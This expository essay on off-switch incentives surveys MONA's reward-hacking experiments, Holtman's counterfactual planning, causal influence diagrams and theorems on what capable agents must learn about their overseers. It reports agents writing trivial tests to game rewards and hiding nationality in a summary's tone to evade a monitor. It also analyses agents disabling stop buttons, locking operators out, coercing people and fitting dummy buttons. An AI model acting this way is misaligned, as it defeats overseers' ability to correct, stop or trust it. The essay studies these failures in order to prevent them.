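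Later evidence suggests that some process feedback may not need human judges. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that learned only from whether solutions were right or wrong also got better at judging individual steps. The two abilities generally improved together, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. The improvement carried over more directly in mathematics than in tasks where the AI acts as an agent. Weaker models sometimes learned to recognize a wrong solution without properly identifying its faulty steps. This approach could ease the dilemma for mathematics, but checking whether each step is correct does not show whether people would approve of the whole plan.

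Garrabrant considered a strict ban on human models because it would give inspectors an easier distinction to check. If a system must never reason about people, inspectors only have to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. Garrabrant thought 20 years of work might make this possible. If the system may reason about people, inspectors have to distinguish honest reasoning from manipulative reasoning, and both draw on the same facts about what people believe and how they react. Garrabrant saw no hope of doing this reliably. Both researchers would also forbid reasoning about agents in general, though Garrabrant was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it.

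Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought iterated amplification more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah expected the ban to become more dangerous as systems grew more capable. A system only somewhat smarter than people probably couldn't deceive them if it knew nothing about them, but a far more intelligent one that wanted resources could quickly learn about people and then act against them. Garrabrant claimed only that the ban's risks were different enough to justify exploring both approaches, not that the ban was safer overall.

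The ban would also limit how developers could use an inspector's findings. They could shut the system down in response, but using the findings as a training signal would give the system feedback on its process, and it could learn what the inspectors look for.

### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, try to keep human judgement of each step while removing the agent's reason to exploit later ones. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

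*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, and the training does not.

In the ten-step factory, disabling the stop button takes the first step. An ordinary agent does it anyway because it expects to make 90 units in total instead of 75. A MONA agent considers only the immediate output, which is 10 units if it leaves the button alone and none if it disables it, and the overseer's approval of each action. It therefore leaves the button alone unless the overseer strongly favours disabling it. It may know that disabling the button would increase later output, but its training doesn't reward it for that increase.

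MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an undesired way through steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. Another copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned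 more reward on average, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written.

The second setting involved loan applications. The agent summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The agent gained 1 point for the rewarded decision and lost 1 for the other, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

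In five runs, the ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing only the nationality on an application did not affect their performance. The monitor made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. A ban on reasoning about people would be similarly hard to enforce if inspectors could read only what a system writes.

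The third setting was a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, but the episode ended when the camera saw one go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera at first. However, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, sometimes with random errors added, so the researchers had built much of the intended behavior into the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this test and examines learned approval.

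### What the overseer still has to know

MONA doesn't require designers to build a human model into the agent, but training rewards the agent for learning what its overseer approves of. Some of that knowledge can enter unintentionally. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the coding agent didn't write trivial tests, since these can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the grader, although told to check correctness, also favoured thorough tests. The researchers had not tried a grader that judged only correctness. Lindner considered their grader a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds ten identical ones odd.

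The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval in the loan test on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model that read the agent's summaries. The agent quickly went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because this influenced the copy. The factory example shows why such approval is dangerous. If the overseer forecasts later output and gives the forecast as approval, leaving the button alone earns 10 units now and 65 in approval, while disabling it earns nothing now and 90 in approval. The totals, 75 and 90, are the same as the ordinary agent's, so the MONA agent disables the button.

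Farquhar and colleagues think one of the safest methods is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This rules out any plan the overseers couldn't carry out, so the researchers expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks if the agent continues the task. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score without saying why.

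A human overseer can make the same mistake without a market. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. An overseer who reads the first paragraph might foresee that the book will sell well and approve, without realising that it will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI. Filan pointed out that the danger arises only when overseers foresee the good result but not the bad way the AI will achieve it. Lindner agreed but thought this unlikely, because someone who can predict the result that well will usually see how it comes about.

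The overseer's knowledge also limits how good the agent can become. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But they doubt that MONA could have learned to play Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top Go players first took for a blunder. Filan was less sure of this, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers because judging an idea is easier than having it, and often sees clearly good research proposals that Lindner would never have thought of.

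Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent trained with MONA still has a reason to influence the approval it gets for its present action, for example by misleading a person into believing that the action will turn out well. An agent with a better model of its overseer could do this more effectively. The researchers therefore advise designers to make each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in it. They don't know how small that would have to be for a system far more capable than its overseers.

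## How modelled people bring the off-switch back into the plan

Assistance games, approval and feedback all make an agent better at predicting people. Holtman's planning world can accommodate this because it removes only the stop button's ability to stop the agent. That world still includes the operator, and a good model of her also predicts what she will do when she presses the button and nothing happens.

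### The operator's next move

Suppose the factory operator presses stop after step 5, sees production carry on, and cuts off the agent's supplies. Output in the last five steps falls to a fraction *f* of normal. In the planning world, the agent makes 100 units if she doesn't press and 50 + 50*f* if she does. At even odds, leaving the button alone is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (50 + 50*f*) = 75 + 25*f*

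Disabling the button first is still worth 90, so the agent disables it whenever *f* is below 0.6. If the operator cuts supplies completely, *f* is 0 and the agent compares 75 with 90, the same comparison it would make if nobody had edited its planning world.

This assumes that she cuts supplies only after a failed press. The agent therefore has to disable the button by keeping her from pressing it, for example by locking the control room door, and she has to ignore the locked door. If the locked door made her cut supplies just as a failed press would, disabling would be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (40 + 50*f*) = 65 + 25*f*, always 10 less than leaving the button alone. If it worried her less, so that output fell only to a fraction *g*, the agent would lock the door when *g* was more than 0.4 above *f*. Whether the agent interferes depends on what this particular operator would take as a sign of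 trouble.

The agent is guarding against something that wouldn't happen in reality. The real button works, so a press ends production and the operator has no reason to cut supplies. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on *New paper*, Holtman's online post announcing the 2020 design. The reader argued that people who use a terminal that does nothing will notice and try to fix the machine, which gives the agent a reason to avoid situations where they use it. Holtman replied that the problem also affects agents with nothing left to learn. More accurate predictions therefore don't remove it, and in the factory they would only give the agent a better estimate of *f*.

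### A car factory under attack

Holtman had already found this effect in the second car factory simulation. As in the first, the agent starts out building petrol cars, people send a reward function favouring electric cars after its sixth action, and the agent can lobby to delay this update. In the second simulation, people can also attack the factory, permanently disabling the equipment for petrol cars. They do this if the agent keeps building petrol cars after the update and the terminal still has no effect, because they conclude that the system is faulty. They normally attack after three steps of unwanted production, but lobbying can delay the attack too.

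The agent with the balancing term never lobbied in the first simulation. In the second, it lobbied against the update at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above.

The cause is the balancing term, which compensates the agent for what it could still have earned under the old reward function. Calculating the compensation requires simulating a virtual future in which the agent ignores the update and keeps trying to build petrol cars. In the second simulation, the people in that future attack, after which the virtual factory can build only electric cars, so the compensation is smaller. By delaying the real update, the agent also delays the virtual attack and increases its compensation.

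This example uses a lobbying power of 0.8 and ignores the discount on later rewards. If the update arrives on time, the virtual attack comes after step 9 unless the agent lobbies. Delaying the attack to the end of the run, at step 25, takes 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 lobbying steps. Only 15 of these fit into the virtual future, because even an agent that lobbies at every step faces the attack after 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15 steps. The agent has to take the other five before the real update.

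| Score at lobbying power 0.8 | No real lobbying | Five real lobbying steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real production before the update | 6 × 20 = 120 | 5 × 20 + 5 × 18 = 190 |
| Virtual petrol cars before the attack | 15 × 18 = 270 | 15 × 18 = 270 |
| Virtual electric cars after the attack | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 |
| Total | 430 | 460 |

The virtual figures matter because, after the update, the agent's real rewards plus the balancing term equal the value of the virtual future.

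At a power of 1 or more, all the lobbying fits into the virtual future. The agent prefers to lobby there because points lost later count for less, so it leaves the real people alone. At a power of 0.3, a real lobbying step loses 2 points immediately and gains at most 3 several steps later. After discounting, that gain can be too small to outweigh the loss.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. But this depends on the people in the virtual future being as easy to dissuade from attacking as from sending the update. If lobbying in the virtual future could not delay the attack, a real lobbying step at power 1 would still lose 2 points but gain 10 by postponing the attack for a step. A powerful agent would then have more reason to lobby than a weak one.

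This is consistent with the proof that the agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal. As Holtman explains in *New paper*, people's use of the terminal can be correlated with other events that the agent is not indifferent to. When the agent tries to manage those events, it may also change how people use the terminal.

### Threats and habits

The agent in the car factory has something to lose from people, but an agent may also gain from them. In an example from Holtman's 2021 paper, an agent rewarded for production considers coercing people into helping. If its world model predicts people accurately, the model will predict that threats work better when people cannot reach the stop button. The button has no effect on the agent in the planning world, but the people there presumably don't know this, and they are less likely to give in while they think they can stop the agent.

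Suppose threats would raise the factory's output to 12 units per step, but only if the agent first spends a step blocking access to the button. Coercion is worth 9 × 12 = 108 units, compared with 100 for ordinary production. If the operator might reach the button first and leave the agent with 90 units, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 56%. Holtman advises overseers to watch for any attempt to block the button. If the world model predicts that they would always reach it first, the agent has no reason to try blocking it.

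Holtman's limit on the expected score offers some further protection. With the limit set at 150, an agent that expected threats to triple its output would foresee 9 × 30 = 270 units and halt before the first step. But an agent that expected 108 units would go ahead, because the limit stops coercion only when the agent expects it to yield far more than ordinary production.

Agents that are compensated for a button press can have a different reason to influence people. The agent that built an arm to press its own button after an unlucky coin toss may not need the arm if it can predict its overseers. Soares and colleagues suggest that it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

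The agent could also have a reason to change when people press stop. Suppose heads is worth 10 points to the agent and tails is worth 0, and the operator presses stop whenever the coin lands heads. Only runs without a press affect the agent's total, and the coin lands tails in all of those, so the agent expects 0 points. It would expect 5 if the operator's decision no longer depended on the coin. Soares and colleagues warn that if people tend to shut an agent down after what it counts as very good news, it has an incentive to modify them so that they no longer do so. Holtman's planning world removes this incentive, along with the incentive to build the arm.

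### People want to be able to stop the machine

People's preferences can also give the agent a direct reason to care about the off-switch. Holtman suggests combining counterfactual planning with an assistance game by using the agent's estimate of a person's reward function in the planning world, either alone or as one term among several. But people probably also want to be able to stop the agent. The off-switch may then affect the agent's score through that preference, even if the designer has removed the stop's effect on the agent in the planning world.

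Modelling people can help keep the off-switch working. A planner that ignores what the off-switch is for dismantles it for its parts, which raises output from 100 units to 105. If the planner has learned that the operator values a working off-switch as much as 20 units of output, it leaves the switch in place. It would also give up nearly 20 units to repair the switch, even if designers had not listed the repair in advance.

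If the agent has instead learned to value the operator's *confidence* that she can stop it, it can take the useful parts out of the button and leave the casing on the wall, so that she still believes the button works.

| What is worth 20 units to the agent | Leave the button alone | Dismantle it openly | Remove the parts but leave the casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that works | 120 | 105 | 105 |
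| The operator's confidence | 120 | 105 | 125 |

As long as the button works and the operator trusts it, her behaviour fits both rows equally well. Regular tests of the button would help tell the two rows apart, and would make a dummy riskier for the agent to install. Even with the right preference, though, the button is worth only 20 units, and the agent would still dismantle it for parts worth more than 30.

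Soares and colleagues give a more extreme example. An agent is supposed to maximise people's satisfaction, and its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. But the agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It has a detailed human model and a goal that refers to people, but neither gives it a reason to accept correction.

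One commenter on the Arbital article about Armstrong's method is more hopeful about learned preferences, and proposes that an AI could adopt its users' preferences about shutdown and changes to its code. The commenter expects this to work if researchers can solve the rest of the AI control problem. That is a demanding condition, because the AI would have to learn that people want control itself and how much it matters to them.

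### The path from action to score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to find such incentives. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, the kind Holtman uses to check for indifference. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its score and circles for everything else.

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. To test whether the system can gain by changing opinions, they imagine showing the user one post while giving that user the opinions a different post would have produced. If this changes the number of clicks, the system can affect its score through the user's opinions, a possibility they call an instrumental control incentive. They prove that, for a single decision, a diagram allows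 such an incentive for a variable *X* if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score.

For the off-switch, an incentive to interfere can return if *any* path runs from the agent's action, through the overseer's control, to the agent's score. The examples so far contain four such paths:

- lock the door → operator cannot press stop → agent keeps working → output
- lock the door → operator never sees a press fail → supplies continue → output
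- block the button → people lose hope of stopping the agent → they give in to threats → output
- fit a dummy button → operator feels in control → learned preference is satisfied

Holtman's planning world removes the first path, which carries the direct incentive. The other three carry indirect incentives, and each goes through a human reaction or preference.

A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that such diagrams can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow shows that one thing *may* affect another, not that it does or by how much. If the operator can reduce output only to 0.8 of normal, the second path exists, but leaving the button alone is worth more (95) than disabling it (90). Designers who rely on such numbers have to be confident about how people will react, which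 isn't necessary if no path exists.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. Removing every such path would therefore prevent deliberate interference with the off-switch, but not accidents, such as a robot breaking the button while moving boxes.

### Which parts of a human model can stay

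Including a fact about people in the model gives the agent no reason to control the off-switch if the agent cannot change the fact, if the fact cannot affect the agent's score, or if the fact affects the score only in ways unrelated to oversight.

| What the world model includes | Can the agent change it? | Can it affect the score? | Possible reason to control the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much weight a worker can safely lift | No | Yes | No |
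| Whether customers like a product | Yes | Yes | No, unless their reaction depends on the switch |
| Whether the operator will press stop | Yes | No, if nothing else follows from the press | No |
| What the operator does if a press fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the operator feels in control | Yes | Yes, if the agent has learned to value it | Yes |

The rows are hard to separate because they can describe the same people. A worker who lifts boxes can also refuse to lift them for a machine that has ignored its stop button, and customers can stop buying its products. A model that predicts these people well in their ordinary roles will probably predict some of these reactions too.

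Preferences are easier to keep in the model if the agent can't change them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent whose score depends on a person's fixed preferences, as in an assistance game. What the person says and does is only evidence of those preferences. This feedback can affect the score only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The agent therefore has no reason to flatter the person, but it might still interrogate them by force to learn their preferences.

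The result assumes that the feedback is private to the agent, meaning it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Pressing a stop button easily breaks this assumption, because the operator remembers pressing it, sees whether the machine stops, and acts accordingly. The press is evidence about what she wants, but it also affects what she does next.

### Changing the people in the plan

One way to discourage interference is to penalise it, for example when a sensor detects a robot restraining someone on their way to the input terminal. Holtman, who considers this example in a 2020 paper, thinks such a penalty could add some protection but sees no practical way to measure every kind of unwanted manipulation. Soares and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that an agent that gains by misleading its programmers will still look for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definition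 of deception.

Holtman also proposes editing the people in the planning world. This requires a world model that designers can read, for example as a list of physical objects. Designers could give the modelled people weapons, allies or abilities that the real people don't have, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. In the factory, imaginary guards might lower the agent's estimated chance of blocking the button from 70% to 30%. Coercion would then be worth 95.4 units instead of 102.6, and the agent would choose ordinary production.

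But stronger people can do more damage when their controls fail. If the same guards helped the operator cut supplies, so that *f* fell from 0.8 to 0.2, leaving the button alone would be worth 80 instead of 95, so the agent would lock the door. Holtman warns that, for this kind of reason, strengthening the modelled people could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous.

Designers could instead remove some of people's real weapons from the planning world. If the modelled operator cannot cut supplies, *f* is 1 and the agent compares 100 with 90, so it leaves the button alone. The real operator can still cut supplies if she needs to. Holtman regards the stop button on the input terminal as an invisible weapon of this kind, although designers can hide its effect without editing a list of objects. Hiding weapons suits this agent better than adding them, but an agent that underestimates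 people may start a conflict it would otherwise have avoided, even if people are then more likely to win. Designers also have to find everything the operator might do after a failed press, such as cutting the power or calling for help instead of stopping deliveries.

Another option is to cut the arrow that leads *into* the press, so that the agent plans as if its actions can't affect whether the operator presses the button. In the factory, the agent would then expect her to press half the time even if it had locked the door. Disabling the button would be worth 65 + 25*f* and leaving it alone 75 + 25*f*, so the agent would leave it alone however she reacted.

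The Arbital article on Armstrong's method shows how this can go wrong when an agent merely treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. The agent can buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it now has a 75% chance of winning. A proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor avoids this by cutting the causal arrows into the button, so that the agent sees no point in linking the button to the ticket. But real presses have causes, and an agent that cannot take them into account might treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

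## How a system can infer what was left out

Designers can try to keep a system ignorant of its overseers only by withholding information about them, and a system that predicts the rest of its world well may work out what they withheld. Withholding information looks simpler than editing the people in the planning world, because designers who edit them have to foresee how those people might react.

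### Facts that give each other away

Yudkowsky illustrates epistemic exclusion with an AI that is a very good mathematician but never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. Deleting 333 from a table of numbers would not achieve this, because the AI could still work out the answer. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so the AI would have to ignore this rule whenever it saw 333. It would also have trouble multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, because the result shows that 333 is 3 × 111 and so not prime. Designers would therefore have to damage methods that the AI needs for other numbers.

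What is in an unseen basement affects the electricity bill, the noise upstairs and what the owner buys, so modeling the basement would help an AI predict all of these. Yudkowsky expects that many simple attempts to prevent this would lead the AI to build something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. A designer who checked for a basement model might then find nothing wrong.

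The same could happen in the ten-step factory. Suppose the designers delete every mention of the operator and her button from the agent's records but leave in the output figures. Half of the past runs made 50 units instead of 100, so an agent that predicts output well will expect production to end after step 5 half the time, without knowing why. It notices a cable, which happens to connect the button, and thinks there is a probability *q* that cutting it would prevent these stops. Cutting the cable takes one step. If the agent is right, the run is worth 90 units. If it is wrong, the run is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. Cutting the cable is therefore worth

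90*q* + 65(1 − *q*) = 65 + 25*q*

Leaving the cable alone is worth 75, so the agent cuts it when *q* is above 0.4. The agent can do this without any concept of an overseer, and even if it thinks it is probably wrong about the cable.

### Traces of people in tasks and places

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI without human models, but they acknowledge that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak some information about human motives. Abstract puzzles, for example, contain information about their designers, especially if the designers use them to encode problems that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant add that developers may want to copy some human ways of thinking because they work well, and that these may carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

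In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have already arranged the places they use to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Their algorithm works backwards from the state of the environment to what people probably wanted. In simple test environments, it inferred which side effects a robot should avoid and how people liked things organised.

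Shah and colleagues want robots to make such inferences because people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. But an agent could learn about its overseers the same way. If boxes cover the whole factory floor except for a clear path to one small panel, someone evidently wants to be able to reach that panel quickly.

Agents may learn about humans even if nobody designs them to. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that agents trained by reinforcement learning implicitly learn about the preferences of humans in their environment. A predictor of human preferences needed less training data when it used information extracted from these agents.

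How much a system learns about people depends heavily on its training data. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers can filter passages about oversight out of the text, but a system could still learn about people from the rest, because people wrote it.

### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

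In 2021, Christiano considered whether hiding information about people from an AI could help make it honest. When developers train an AI to answer questions, they want it to report what it believes. But it might instead learn to predict what a human would say, which would earn just as much reward in training. If prediction is easier to learn than honesty, the AI may repeat people's mistakes. An AI that knew too little to predict people might have to answer honestly.

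Christiano describes two ways an AI could come to answer like this. In the first, it already has a human model and reuses it to predict the expected answer. An AI with no information about people could not do this, so perfect secrecy would solve the problem. But Christiano thinks leaks are inevitable, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. This knowledge helps an AI predict human answers but may not help it answer honestly, so training could produce something between an honest AI and one that predicts human answers. Christiano thinks a moderate leak might be harmless but would be uncomfortable relying on that.

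In the second, the AI learns to translate its own picture of the world into the human one and answers from the translation. Secrecy can't prevent this because the AI can learn how people see the world from the training answers. For example, an AI might detect a loose wire behind a stop button when its trainers can see only the casing. If the trainers say that the button works whenever the casing looks intact, the AI can learn from their answers alone to report on the casing and ignore the wire.

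Christiano also objects more generally that this would be security through obscurity, because the AI would become more sophisticated while its safety still depended on the same fixed set of facts staying hidden. Christiano therefore prefers methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its own training well. Secrecy might be more durable if developers used additional AI systems to make the training process too complex for the AI to predict, and added more of them as it improved. Christiano compares this to hiding a cryptographic key instead of hiding how the code works. Still, hiding information about people does defeat Christiano's specific arguments that honesty would be hard to learn, so Christiano might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

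Developers would also need to check that the secrecy had worked. They could train a second AI, the adversary, to extract the forbidden facts from the first AI's internal states, and train the first AI until the adversary failed. But this tests the first AI only if the adversary does not already know the facts.

Developers can use simulations to test whether an AI has inferred certain secrets, such as the location of a button. They could run many simulated factories and put the button on one of four walls at random in each. If an adversary that sees only the AI's internal states identifies the right wall much more than a quarter of the time, those states contain information about the button's location.

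The method doesn't work for facts about what people are like, because nobody can repeat the training in worlds where people are different. If developers train the adversary to answer questions about people, it may learn the answers itself. Developers could prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, but then the first AI might be able to disguise what it knows. An adversary could therefore help developers hide the position of a particular button, but would help much less with hiding the fact that people like to be able to stop machines.

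### What a capable agent must have learned

Some of this leakage is a mathematical consequence of being good at many tasks. The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, limits how inaccurate the world model hidden in a capable agent's policy can be. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
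- The probability of each result of an action does not change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and does not choose at random.

The agent receives goals that consist of up to *n* parts to complete in order, such as going to a machine, switching it on and coming back. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the highest probability any agent could achieve. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂* with

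|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof derives *P̂* from the agent's choices in a series of bets. For example, a switch starts a machine with probability 0.3, and the agent has to try it 20 times. Before it begins, the agent must commit to either at most *r* successful starts or more than *r*. A perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 5 or less, and "at most *r*" when it is 6 or more. The change between 5 and 6 implies a probability of about 6 in 20. Nobody has to look inside the agent or know how its developers trained it.

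For an agent that always does as well as possible on goals with 101 parts, the maximum error is about 0.07 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, the maximum error is 0.014, which is larger than *P*. The theorem therefore does not require such an agent to represent an event this rare as possible. A rare stop can still matter in a long task. An agent that runs for 10,000 steps with a 1% chance of being stopped halfway loses 50 steps on average.

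Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful. The researchers could still recover an accurate model if an agent did well enough on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. For agents that act at random, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half, because an agent that chose each bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent even though its choices would reveal nothing.

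The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the theorem refer to the real state of the world. The agent has to know the real odds to choose the better bet, even if it never sees whether it won. Cifuentes points out that goals about observations might not require this knowledge. If the factory agent's goal were about a number on a production counter, the agent would have to predict when the counter would stop, but not whether a person or a blown fuse would stop it.

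Withholding a fact from an agent's inputs may not keep it out of the agent's memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that if an agent performs well on average, its memory must distinguish situations that look the same but call for different confident predictions. Suppose an operator is on shift half the time, and an alarm leads to a stop 80% of the time when she is on shift and 20% of the time when she is away. An agent that cannot tell whether she is on shift will predict stops correctly only half the time, while one that can will be right 80% of the time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies agents that have to infer a hidden factor from experience, so any information they have about it must be in their memory.

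### Which overseers the theorems cover

Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An inspector who watches the factory but never intervenes has no effect on output, so an agent can meet every production target without knowing she exists. But an operator who stops half the runs after step 5 affects every goal that takes more than five steps. An agent that does well on a wide range of such goals must have learned how often production stops, though not necessarily that a person stops it.

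Some goals refer to people directly. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a robot has to repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it needs to estimate its chances of finding the engineer and of repairing the machine. By contrast, the goal of MuZero, Thornley's example of an ignorant system, is to win games. Its off-switch has no bearing on how to do that, so the theorems give no reason to think that MuZero represents the switch.

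*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the things that affect its score. If oversight affects the score, the model would include it. However, the proof covers only decisions, such as predictions, that do not change the relevant parts of the environment. It therefore does not apply directly to an agent that can disable its off-switch.

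An agent with a single goal may need to know much less, but its behaviour still reveals something about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that any policy is optimal in only a small share of possible environments. In the factory, for example, spending a step to disable the button is the best policy only if the chance of a press is above 0.2.

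The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover permanent shutdown or agents that care only about the immediate result of each action. It excludes permanent shutdown because an agent that stays off forever can't return to any other state, and the proof needs the agent to be able to repeat an event many times. A capable agent might still learn about permanent shutdown in other ways, such as by seeing people scrap other machines. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about immediate results need not have learned a world model, even if it performs perfectly. MONA trains agents in a similar way, but it also rewards them for learning what their overseers approve of.

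Real agents often know some parts of their environment much better than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, note that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of anything irrelevant to its goals. They also prove that an imperfect agent that considers only its present state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They test the agent on goals that depend on a single transition, meaning one possible result of one action in one state, rather than judging the agent as a whole. In a 625-cell maze, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door in places where it had passed this test, but it behaved erratically and often went in circles where it had failed.

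Designers could use this method to test whether an agent knows what happens after the stop button is pressed, provided the agent can restart and repeat the test. If the agent passes, the attempt to keep it ignorant has failed. If it doesn't pass, it may still know, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, poor performance may come from bad planning instead of a wrong world model.

### Would a capable system close the gap?

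An agent might notice that something is missing from its world model and try to find it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, an online post, argues that this is likely, though it discusses a different exclusion. Yudkowsky had suggested stopping an AI from thinking about powerful AIs elsewhere in the universe, in case they found a way to exploit it. In the post's scenario, an AI slightly more intelligent than its makers notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about this subject. The AI sees that its makers probably installed the block to protect it. But a hostile AI could have installed the same block to cover its tracks, and the AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. The post calls such exclusions "metastable", roughly meaning that they last only until something disturbs them. It concedes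 that this is only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

An agent in the factory could have a simpler reason to investigate. If its world model leaves out the stop, it expects to make 100 units in every run but makes only 50 in half of them. An agent that learns from its mistakes should notice such a regular error. If finding the cause takes one step, the agent's average output in that run falls from 75 units to 65. It can then disable the button in later runs and make 90 units in each instead of an average of 75, so a single later run more than makes up for the loss.

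This argument applies to secrets that the agent would benefit from discovering. It is much weaker for Holtman's planner, which gains nothing in its planning world by discovering how the stop works, though its learning system may already have learned this. Yudkowsky's definition of an exclusion sets a similar standard, under which a stable exclusion would be one where the AI does not *want* to model the excluded subject and would not change this if it could rewrite itself.

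Yudkowsky's reply to the difficulties is that an exclusion in practice only needs to be good enough for its purpose. For instance, designers who want to stop an AI from modelling people in great detail could give it a restricted human model and accept some errors in its other predictions.

Incomplete models can even improve performance. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) tested planners for a robot arm that moves objects on a table. A planner whose model covered only actions likely to work had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than one with a full model. But when they gave a planner the wrong list of workable actions, it failed badly even with a perfect simulator. Leaving things out therefore does little harm only if the task doesn't need them.

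How much of a leak the designers can tolerate depends on how much the agent could gain by disabling the switch. In the ten-step factory, the agent cuts the suspicious cable only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that this will prevent the stops, so a leak is tolerable if it leaves the agent less confident than that. If the operator stops half of all *T*-step runs at the midpoint, the threshold is 4/*T*.

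| Length of the run | Confidence needed before cutting the cable is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 40% |
| 100 steps | 4% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.4% |

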